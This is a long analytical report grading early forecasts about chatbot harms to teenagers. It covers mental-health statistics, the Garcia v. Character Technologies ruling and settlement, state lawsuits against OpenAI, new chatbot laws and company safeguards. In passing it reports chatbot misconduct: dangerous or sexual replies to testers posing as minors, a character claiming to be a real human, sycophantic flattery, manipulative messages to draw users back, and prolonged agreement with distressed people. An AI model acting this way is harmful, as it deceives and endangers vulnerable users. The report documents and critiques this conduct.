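Broader measures of teenage distress have improved since chatbots arrived. In the CDC's 2023 survey, 40 percent of high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, down from 42 percent in 2021. A yearly household survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration found that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21 percent in 2021 to about 15 percent in 2024. These figures count against any forecast that chatbots would quickly cause a visible national surge in teenage depression. They don't show that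 chatbots helped, because both comparisons start during the pandemic, and many teenagers would probably have recovered anyway.

Researchers would learn more by comparing individuals. Among only the young people who confided in chatbots, 52 extra deaths on top of 260 would be about three times the variation expected from chance. To detect that increase, researchers would need to know which of the young people who died had confided in a chatbot and how distressed they had been beforehand. Chatbot companies hold much of the information about who confided, and health services hold some of the information about earlier distress.

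### The two grades

Even on the lenient reading, the wellbeing claim requires evidence that confiding increases either dependence or distress in under-18s. Cross-sectional surveys can't provide this, however large. The Chinese study found that distress led to dependence, not the reverse, while Maheux's preliminary data suggest that harm may run in both directions. The best studies of adults found small or inconsistent effects, and teenagers may react differently. The grade is **cannot yet be judged**. "Not borne out" would be too harsh on the forecasters, because the studies done so far could easily have missed a moderate harm to teenagers or a severe harm to a few of them.

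The claim that chatbots help has more support when people of all ages are counted. Therapy chatbots have reduced depression in short trials, and short-term studies suggest that companion chatbots can ease loneliness. This evidence meets the lenient reading of the claim, which requires only brief relief or help to adults, so the overall grade is **partly borne out**. It doesn't meet the strict reading because the trials have not shown that the relief lasts or extends to minors.

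It is not yet possible to judge whether confiding in chatbots improved the mental health of under-18s specifically. Many young users say chatbots helped them, and some are probably right. But most of the good trial results come from products designed for therapy, while most teenagers who confide in a chatbot use ChatGPT or another general-purpose assistant.

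## How courts, governments and companies responded

In December 2022, Marcus predicted a first death tied to a chatbot. He also wrote that companies' use of language models was essentially unregulated and that product liability lawsuits might follow the harm. The lawsuits were easier to predict, but they still matter because they tested whether existing law could protect young users before legislators wrote new laws.

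### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's death. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied computing services and later rehired the founders. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, ruled on their request on 20 May 2025, taking Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage.

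Judge Conway's *Order* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require physical contact for that claim, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia. Conway let the other claims proceed, including those for a defective product, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She also allowed claims that Google had supplied a component and knowingly assisted, although Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. The founders could still contest her jurisdiction over them after 90 days of evidence-gathering.

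It mattered a great deal whether the app was a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. Character Technologies said its app was a service. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected legal claims over killings allegedly inspired by a video game or film.

Conway separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote, such as sexual messages, from those about the app's design. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed. The court in that case treated the app as a product.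 Conway held that Character.AI was also a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in the Lyft app. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what the chatbot says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, though a jury might have disagreed.

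She also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control. This gives early warnings some legal weight, since a written warning makes it harder for a company to say later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Garcia's complaint alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried users would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a program's text.

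Some lawyers think strict liability is the wrong approach. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that courts see AI's victims but can't weigh all its benefits, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This objection is strongest when a lawsuit would force a company to withdraw a chatbot, and weaker when the claim is about age checks, which a company can add while keeping the chatbot available to adults.

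### What the ruling left open on free speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred every claim. Conway accepted part of this argument, holding that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who were not allowed to buy beer.

Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI.

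Courthouse News overstated Conway's ruling when it reported that she had said language models "are not speech". She left the issue undecided, and more evidence or better arguments could have changed the result. The free speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory and noted that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. It also pointed out that a defendant can't automatically appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties settled before trial, so the ruling remains one judge's preliminary view. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

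### The settlement and the bankruptcy

According to the newspaper Dawn, the two sides told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle", but did not disclose the terms. Conway dismissed the case the same day, Legal Newsline reported. The parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask her to reopen the case. In February a Florida law firm was still demanding a share of the fees from the settlement, which Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described as pending.

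The settlement is not a finding against Character.AI, since companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of losing it. When the terms are secret, outsiders can't infer anything from the size of the payment. The settlement also meant that no jury would hear the evidence about what the company knew and when.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million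 a month. The company would therefore have lost money even without the lawsuits, though legal costs probably made its position worse.

On 2 December Character.ai named the winners of its bankruptcy auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app and the brand with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The app's buyer will also get 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Thirty-nine states and Washington, DC, had set nine conditions for any sale, on matters such as user data. In November, Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)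 reported that the 48-page draft contract included none of them. The court could still add protections when it approves the sale.

### The cases against OpenAI

By December, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were before one judge in San Francisco as coordinated proceeding 5431. Coordinating them lets the judge decide shared legal questions once, though each family still has to prove its own case. KQED reported on 1 December that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

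OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Like Character Technologies, it argues that its chatbot is a service, not a product. Conway's ruling may help the families answer that argument, but she was a federal judge applying Florida law, so the San Francisco judge does not have to follow her.

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). It also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

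Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, although each state sued in its own courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking who was a child. A day earlier, a mother had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

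The states have accused companies of deceiving consumers, which is easier to prove than a bereaved family's claim that ChatGPT contributed to a person's death. The family's claim is very hard to prove when the person was already in distress, whereas a state can concentrate on the gap between what the company promised and what its product did. Tests in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to fictional 13-year-olds are directly relevant to a promise of safety, though they are weak evidence about any particular death.

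As of early December 2026, no court seems to have found a chatbot company liable for harming a young user. The nearest thing to an official finding of fault came in April 2025, when the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the owner of Replika, €5 million for breaking data protection law, partly over its lack of age checks. The authority did not rule on whether the chatbot had injured anyone.

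### When the rules arrived

Regulators with suitable existing powers could act quickly. The Italian authority issued its first order against Replika five weeks after Marcus's prediction appeared. In October 2023 the British data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap, saying the company might not have properly assessed the risks My AI posed to children. The regulator closed the case in 2024 after Snap revised its assessment. Both regulators used general data protection law, which contains few rules about what a chatbot may tell a child.

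Rules written for chatbots came nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The law applies to users of all ages and has no special rules for minors.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social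 needs, so it may cover ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. That matters because teenagers who confide in chatbots mostly use general-purpose assistants. The law's weakness is that these protections apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so a child who enters a false birthdate may not get them.

The federal government investigated but was slower to make rules. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about the risks of Snap's My AI chatbot to young users to the Justice Department. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate and lacked concrete evidence. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they measured and limited harm to children from chatbots that act as companions.

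The same month, Garcia (2025) and other parents testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Garcia said a chatbot's memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Senator Bennet had asked five technology companies about the same dangers almost 30 months earlier. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors.

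Britain's Online Safety Act has required many online services to protect children from harmful content since July 2025, but legislators wrote it mainly for search engines and sites where users share content. It therefore covered some chatbots but not others, and in February 2026 the government said it would close the gap. Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that require companion chatbots, from March 2026, to keep minors away from sexual and self-harm content.

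| In effect | Place | Measure | Written for chatbots? | Months since Marcus's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy | Order against Replika | No | 1 |
| October 2023 | United Kingdom | Preliminary notice against Snap | No | 9 |
| February 2025 | European Union | AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including age | No, covers AI in general | 25 |
| July 2025 | United Kingdom | Online Safety Act's duties to protect children | No, covers some chatbots | 31 |
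| November 2025 | New York | AI companion law | Yes, for all ages | 34 |
| January 2026 | California | Senate Bill 243 | Yes, with rules for minors | 36 |
| March 2026 | Australia | Online safety codes | Partly, with rules for companion chatbots | 38 |

On its strict reading, the response claim is graded **borne out**. That reading required that no rules written for chatbots and minors be in force before the first death of a minor publicly tied to a chatbot, and that lawsuits follow the harm. Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, about two years before New York's law took effect and 26 months before California's. Even October 2024, when Garcia's lawsuit first linked a minor's death to a chatbot, was more than a year before either law took effect.

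The best counterexample is Italy, where the regulator acted over risks to minors before any of these deaths. Its order applied to one company in one country, so it doesn't change the grade, but "essentially no regulation" was too sweeping for Europe. Marcus deserves only modest credit for the forecast, because legislators seldom write rules for a product before it exists, and anyone who remembered how late they were to regulate social media could have guessed that they would be late again.

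### What the companies changed

Most of the important safeguards for young users followed bad publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator's order.

| Company | What came first | What the company then did |
|---|---|---|
| Luka | Italian order, February 2023 | Added an age check to Replika |
| Snap | Published tests of My AI, March 2023 | Told the chatbot whether a user was a teenager, April 2023 |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Added crisis pop-ups, then a separate model for teenagers |
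| OpenAI | The Raine family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026 |
| Meta | Reuters' report on its chatbot rules, August 2025 | Retrained its chatbots, then suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 |
| Character.AI | More lawsuits and questions from regulators, 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 |

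A change that a company made after a lawsuit wasn't necessarily caused by it. Character.AI announced suicide prevention resources and protections for children on the day Garcia sued, according to an Associated Press report carried by WUFT (2025). Such features take more than a day to design, so the company must have been working on them already, though it may have known that a lawsuit was coming. The evidence that outside pressure led to a change is better for Meta, which confirmed that it removed the passages allowing romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the end of open-ended chat.

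OpenAI's parental controls let a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems and reviewers think the teenager may be in serious danger. The controls help only families who set them up, and many young people who ask chatbots about their feelings tell nobody that they do. OpenAI also uses age prediction, which does not rely on parents. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the topics and times of their conversations, and applies the teenage restrictions if the estimate is uncertain. Adults who are wrongly restricted can prove their age.

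There is little evidence that any of these changes reduced harm. The best evidence is that ChatGPT became better at refusing sexual requests from testers posing as minors, though it named crisis hotlines less often after OpenAI launched its teen mode. None of the tests measured whether real teenagers hurt themselves less often or felt better. Safeguards may have prevented some deaths, which would also have lowered Marcus's count, but the companies have not published figures that would show this.

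Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s went furthest. The company ended those conversations rather than keep trying to make them safe, leaving minors able only to create stories and videos, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. The ban should have protected teenagers from the app's characters if they gave their real age. It could not stop them from using another chatbot, and there seem to be no published figures on how many did.

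## Which forecasters and which kinds of reasoning did best

Four of the seven claims came true in substance, two came partly true, and one cannot yet be judged.

| Claim | Main forecasters | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Use claim:** large numbers of teenagers would confide in chatbots | Kuyda and a16z, about people of all ages | Borne out |
| **Content claim:** chatbots would give minors dangerous or sexual replies despite safeguards | Harris, and Snap in its own launch notice | Borne out |
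| **First-death claim:** the first death publicly tied to a chatbot would come in 2023 | Marcus | Borne out |
| **Scale claim:** more such incidents would follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Marcus | Partly borne out |
| **Wellbeing claim:** confiding in chatbots would foster dependence and worsen young people's mental health | O'Brien, Greenfield and Bhavnani, Kushnir, Google's safety staff | Cannot yet be judged |
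| **Benefit claim:** chatbots would relieve loneliness or distress | Kuyda, Pennebaker, many clinicians | Partly borne out overall; cannot yet be judged for under-18s |
| **Response claim:** rules would lag behind deployment and lawsuits would come after the harm | Marcus | Borne out |

Forecasters did best when they predicted what people and companies would do. Their predictions about how chatbot conversations would affect young people's minds have much less support, partly because anyone can read a bad reply, while measuring an effect on depression takes years and a comparison group. Forecasters who stuck to visible events therefore had an advantage that had little to do with insight.

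Seven grades are too few to rank the forecasters reliably, and most forecasters mixed several kinds of reasoning. But we can see which arguments led to which predictions and where each argument went wrong.

### Testing the product

For the content claim, the best method was to type a few messages into the chatbot. Raskin and Fowler did this with My AI in March 2023, and Harris then predicted that fixing the failures they found would not prevent others. Testers have kept finding others since. For example, ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported that a dermatologist character on Character.AI gave medical advice to a tester posing as a 13-year-old and then claimed to be a real human.

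A test is much weaker evidence of how many children will get such replies. Fowler was more careful about this in *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI* than many people who repeated the findings. Fowler judged that any harm from My AI was probably limited for the time being, because only paying subscribers could use it. Snap opened the chatbot to everyone five weeks later.

Tests also draw attention to whichever product the testers chose. My AI became the standard example of a chatbot unsafe for teenagers. But by 2026 very few young AI users named it or any other social media chatbot as the one they used most, so parents who remembered only its name would have been watching the wrong app.

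### Reasoning from business incentives

In a talk just before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Harris and Raskin argued that social media companies had competed for attention, so their software learned to show people whatever kept them scrolling. They predicted that chatbot companies would compete to become the user's closest relationship, in a "race to intimacy". This could happen without anyone intending harm, because a company that held back would lose users to one that didn't.

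This argument anticipated failures that no test could have found in March 2023, because the products did not exist yet. Meta's staff later approved rules that allowed romantic talk with children, and OpenAI trained a model partly on users' thumbs-up votes, which led it to flatter them. Companion chatbots also kept messaging people who tried to leave. When two adult journalists at KQED stopped answering a character they were testing, it sent one of them several unprompted messages to get her to come back.

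But Harris and Raskin also thought that whichever chatbot became most intimate with people would win the market, and Character.AI is a strong counterexample. Its active users spent about two hours a day on the site in 2023, yet it lost money, closed open-ended chat to minors and filed for bankruptcy. The company faced computing costs, lawsuits and bad publicity as well as competition for users.

An argument from incentives can also explain opposite outcomes, because its author can attribute looser safeguards to competition and tighter ones to fear of lawsuits. It is a forecast only if the author says beforehand which pressure will be stronger.

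### Multiplying a small risk by many users

Among his reasons for expecting more deaths, Marcus pointed out that scale matters. The reasoning behind this is a simple multiplication:

expected deaths = number of users × risk per user

With enough users, even a tiny risk will lead to a death somewhere. This reasoning helped predict whether a death would occur but was little help in predicting how many would follow. Among 100 million users, a risk of one in 100,000 means 1,000 deaths, and a risk of one in 10 million means 10. Nobody in 2023 could have said which risk was closer to the truth.

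About 20 further deaths had been publicly linked to chatbots by December 2026. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users earlier that year, so this was roughly one publicly linked death for every 45 million users. A forecaster who had made the seemingly cautious guess of one in a million would have expected 900 deaths. The rate of publicly linked deaths doesn't measure the risk of being killed by a chatbot, because some deaths never become public and the chatbot may not have caused the ones that did.

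The same multiplication can estimate benefits. If a chatbot talked one user in a million out of suicide, it would save 900 lives. Marcus accepted that chatbots would give some good advice, but he estimated only the number of harmful incidents.

### Extrapolating from adult users

Researchers had almost no data on teenagers in 2023, so people on both sides relied on evidence from adults. Xie and Pentina, who had interviewed adult Replika users, warned that attachment to a chatbot could become addictive and harm real-life relationships. Kuyda described how Replika had helped her customers and predicted that everyone would have an AI friend.

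Both were right that some people would form strong attachments, and this has since happened among teenagers as well. Medina, Akter and Razi (2025) studied 318 Reddit posts in which users who gave their age as 13 to 17 described their reliance on Character.AI, and compared these accounts with models of behavioural addiction. The posts show that such teenagers exist, as O'Brien had predicted, but not how common they are, because people who write about an app on a forum devoted to it are not typical users.

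Adult Replika users were a poor guide to the average teenager for a similar reason. They had gone looking for a companion, whereas many teenagers first used a chatbot for homework.

People continued to reason this way after 2023. A post on After Babel, a site run by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, reported that 8 percent of adult Replika users said the chatbot had displaced their relationships with people, as did 13 percent of those in crisis. It then asked what would happen if 13-year-olds had the same tools. The question implies that the effect would be worse, but 87 percent of the adults in crisis had not reported it. Teenagers may be more impressionable than adults, as the post argues, but they also see classmates and family nearly every day, which many lonely adults do not. The effect on teenagers could therefore be larger or smaller.

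### Arguing from unmet need for care

Many hopeful forecasts started from the number of people who needed help and couldn't get it. In 2023 Stover cited a government survey in which 11.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had experienced serious mental illness in the past year. She also noted that mental health start-ups had recently raised more venture capital than those making apps for any other medical problem. Clinicians and investors concluded that an inexpensive listener available at any hour would find plenty of users.

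Forecasters who expected young people without anyone to confide in to turn to chatbots were right. Many who had friends and family to talk to did so too. But the need for someone to talk to was evidence of demand for chatbots, and it didn't show that they would help.

The argument also misled people because it didn't distinguish between kinds of chatbots. The best trial results came from chatbots built to deliver a specific therapy, but teenagers mostly confided in products built for other purposes. The people who most need help are also often those a bad reply could hurt most, so a forecaster could have used the same statistics to predict harm, as Senator Bennet did.

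### The analogy with social media

Greenfield and Bhavnani expected generative AI to make social media more addictive. Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and said humanity had lost. Legislators were still comparing AI to social media three years later. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, discusses what lawmakers can learn from social media policy.

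Two predictions depend on the analogy with social media. The first was that companies would release products to children and deal with the problems later, while governments reacted slowly. This came true, and the history of social media supports it well, since few people dispute how long legislators took. The second was that chatbots would damage teenagers' mental health as social media had. That assumes social media did so, which researchers still dispute.

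In 2023 the evidence against social media looked fairly strong. The US Surgeon General issued a warning that May. Stover reported that the warning cited a study in which 12- to 15-year-olds who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health outcomes. Haidt made the fullest case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, arguing that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The rise began around the time teenagers got smartphones, appeared in several countries, and was especially steep among girls.

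Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, criticized Haidt's book in a Nature review. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt described and had found small associations or none. Most of the data were correlational. Studies that followed people over time suggested that young people who already had mental health problems used social media more, or used it differently. She also pointed to other likely causes of distress in the United States, including violence, discrimination and economic hardship. Haidt replied that experiments as well as correlations supported his view, and that his critics had no alternative explanation that fitted so many countries.

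Their dispute is much the same as the one over surveys of chatbot users, in which distress could be either the cause or the result. An analogy can't settle that question for chatbots when nobody has settled it for social media. Suppose a reader in 2023 thought there was a 60 percent chance that social media had seriously harmed teenagers' mental health. Suppose the same reader thought that, if it had, there was a 50 percent chance that chatbots would do so too. The analogy would then support a forecast of only

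0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

or 30 percent, before adding any other reasons to expect harm.

People suspect social media of harming teenagers by making them compare themselves with their peers and seek public approval, and by exposing them to bullying. A private conversation with a chatbot involves none of these, as Pennebaker noted in the case of "likes". Teenagers can still lose sleep talking to a chatbot, so the analogy with social media works better for that harm. It is little help with dangers that come from the chatbot's own replies, such as encouragement to keep a plan secret.

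In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, recalls a 1941 study which concluded that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She describes such panics as a recurring cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the alarm but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, without a theory carried over from the last technology. Before they have produced useful results, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it.

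Chatbots have followed this pattern quite closely. Bennet wrote to the companies within weeks of the My AI tests, but more than three years later researchers had hardly begun to follow young users over time. But Orben was explaining how societies respond to technologies, and her account does not imply that every alarm is false. A forecaster who assumed that chatbots would be as harmless as radio would have missed both the dangerous replies and the court cases. The comparison with past panics is also an analogy, and it has the same weakness.

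### Marcus on other subjects

Marcus made three of the four claims that came at least partly true and could be traced to a single person. That record suggests skill, but someone who predicts a dozen harms from every new technology will sometimes be right. A fairer check would include his April 2023 forecasts that misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably affect society more than bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots.

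Marcus was especially alarmed about misinformation. In December 2022, in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022), he described the new systems as an imminent threat to "the fabric of society". Another version of the essay, Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, warned of an avalanche of misinformation. He was right that people would produce a great deal of it, but the consequences have been milder than he expected. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

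The 2026 American midterm elections were a harder test because campaigns used far more AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 spending it implies was only about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the ads, and the party lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that the ads had not swayed voters. The defeat alone wouldn't prove this, since the party might have lost by more without the ads.

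Marcus had also feared an "atmosphere of mistrust", which is harder to grade. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts still worried that voters would begin to doubt real footage, but that finding doesn't measure how many voters do.

Other forecasters had done better on misinformation and had given a reason. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* was written by researchers who had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution limits an influence campaign. Their argument may also explain why Marcus did better on chatbot deaths. A propagandist has to find readers for fake articles, but a chatbot's user is already waiting for an answer, so a bad reply directly reaches the person it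 might hurt.

His cybercrime forecast has held up better. In March 2023 Marcus was already collecting examples of scams that used chatbots and cloned voices, and criminals have since made AI a routine tool. He gave no figure to check, but the direction was right. His 2023 forecast of "significant disruptions" to jobs in the medium term cannot yet be judged, because "medium term" has no clear end date. He later became more cautious. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus expected AI to replace less than 10 percent of the workforce in 2025, and probably less than 5 percent. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* lists a column of his from April 2026 with nine reasons why AI wasn't going to take people's jobs yet.

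Marcus deserves credit for reviewing his own predictions in public. At the start of 2025, he admitted that the effects of misinformation had been "less than I feared" and that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He judged his forecasts about AI's technical limits more generously, but AI has advanced much faster in 2026 than those forecasts suggested.

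He also began to sort his predictions by confidence, which he had not done in 2022. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. But several of them were that things would carry on as before: chatbots would keep making things up, copyright lawsuits would continue, and few radiologists would lose their jobs to AI.

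State of AI Report's *Predictions*, the published record of an annual survey of the field, counts 31 of the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 reports as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses, a strict hit rate of 53 percent. Because its forecasters mostly chose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover within a year, their 53 percent may reflect more skill than Marcus's 94 percent.

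In a much larger check of Marcus's record, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and found that Marcus did best when he was specific and technical. But language models scored the claims, and many of those claims were about language models' failings. In a discussion copied on frontpage, the dataset's creator conceded that he had no good answer to this circularity.

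Forecasters' reasoning matters as well as their results. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls an earlier review of well-known futurists which found that both their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong. Marcus's reasoning about deaths was partly right. He stressed that chatbots gave incompetent advice because they didn't understand human psychology, but in many of the later cases the families' main complaint was that the chatbot had agreed with a vulnerable person for weeks or months. His brief remark about intimacy came closer to what the families describe.

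He named a year for the first death and ranked the dangers, so he was not simply predicting every possible disaster. But he was pessimistic about nearly everything to do with language models, and the danger he stressed most has so far caused less harm than he feared.

### Harris, Raskin and an optimist

Harris and Raskin's record is more uneven. They were right about My AI's failures and about companies competing for intimacy. But in the same talk they predicted that "2024 will be the last human election", by which they meant that people would still stand for office but whoever had more computing power would win. Simon and Altay's findings count against this, as does the 2026 defeat of the party whose supporters paid for most of the AI advertising.

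They also said 2023 would be the year when checking someone's identity by voice or appearance stopped working. Scammers did start cloning voices, as Raskin noted at the time, but occasional failures don't make these checks useless. The pair were much more reliable when describing a product they had just used or a commercial pressure they could point to than when forecasting the fate of democracy.

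Like many optimists, Marc Andreessen was better at predicting that people would adopt a technology than at judging which products would last or do them good. His 2011 essay *Why Software Is Eating the World* was broadly right that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. But one of his examples was the discount site Groupon, which lost most of its stock market value within about a year of going public. In 2023, he forecast that every child would have an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. Even if that happened, it wouldn't show that the tutors helped children.

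### What few people foresaw

Hardly anyone in 2023 expected teenagers to confide mainly in general-purpose assistants, although forecasters could have predicted it from public figures. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by early 2023, and Chai claimed 5 million. If one in 20 ChatGPT users had confided in it, that group would have been as large as Chai's entire user base. Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA also suggested that people would confide in a program whether or not anyone sold it as a friend. Google's safety staff came closest to predicting this, because they worried about ordinary users asking an assistant for life advice.

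Researchers on children and media were slow to notice even the companion apps. In the Children and Screens webinar *AI companions and kids*, Michael Robb of Common Sense Media doubted that anyone had known the term "AI companion" a year earlier. The investment firm a16z had used it in June 2023. Researchers who read investors' writing could have started asking teenagers about these apps much sooner.

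Few forecasters expected harm to build up over months of conversation. The testers showed what a chatbot might write in an afternoon, and Fowler explicitly left open what a long relationship with one would do. Harris and Raskin imagined chatbots that would spend six years building a relationship with someone, but they thought the purpose would be to change the person's politics.

Forecasters could have predicted from the available clues that a lonely person's hundredth conversation with a chatbot might be more dangerous than the first. The Belgian man had talked to a chatbot for six weeks, and adult Replika users had described attachments that developed gradually. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. The effect of chatbots remembering earlier conversations was harder to foresee,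 because most of them could not yet do it.

Many early warnings focused on children, but 16 of the 21 people whose deaths had been publicly tied to a chatbot by December 2026 were adults. Most users are also adults, so these numbers don't show that adults are at greater risk. Still, a forecast limited to minors would have missed most of the known deaths. A few people did consider adults. Østergaard warned about anyone prone to psychosis, and Stover wrote in 2023 that chatbots might threaten adults' mental health too. She cited official estimates that 12.3 million American adults had seriously thought about suicide in 2021 and 1.7 million had attempted it. Marcus's suggestion to keep unaccompanied minors away from chatbots would not have protected these adults.

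## How to forecast the harms of the next product

Before a chatbot goes on sale, its maker can find out roughly who will use it and how it replies to a child in trouble. Regulators and journalists can often learn much the same from an early copy and a few surveys. In 2023 most forecasters used such knowledge to give warnings without a number or a date. This section describes a procedure for producing a probability that someone can check. It uses the example of an invented voice companion for children under 13, due to go on sale on 1 January 2027, and all the figures for it are also invented.

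### Users and likely uses

The forecaster starts by listing who will use the product, including people the company doesn't want as users. An age label is a poor guide to who will use it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested three talking toys, notes that some AI toys labelled 13 and over are cuddly and have advertising that shows children aged 3 to 8.

The list of uses should also go beyond the advertised one. Nearly half of parents have bought AI toys or considered buying them, according to *AI in the Toy Box* (Common Sense Media, 2026). In the same poll, 70 percent said it was very important that a toy help their child learn, and 56 percent explicitly did not want it to be a companion. But the toys Common Sense Media tested remember conversations and present themselves as friends. A child might accept that friendship whatever the parents intended, so the forecaster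 should expect bedtime talks, secrets and complaints about parents as well as spelling practice.

### Testing long conversations

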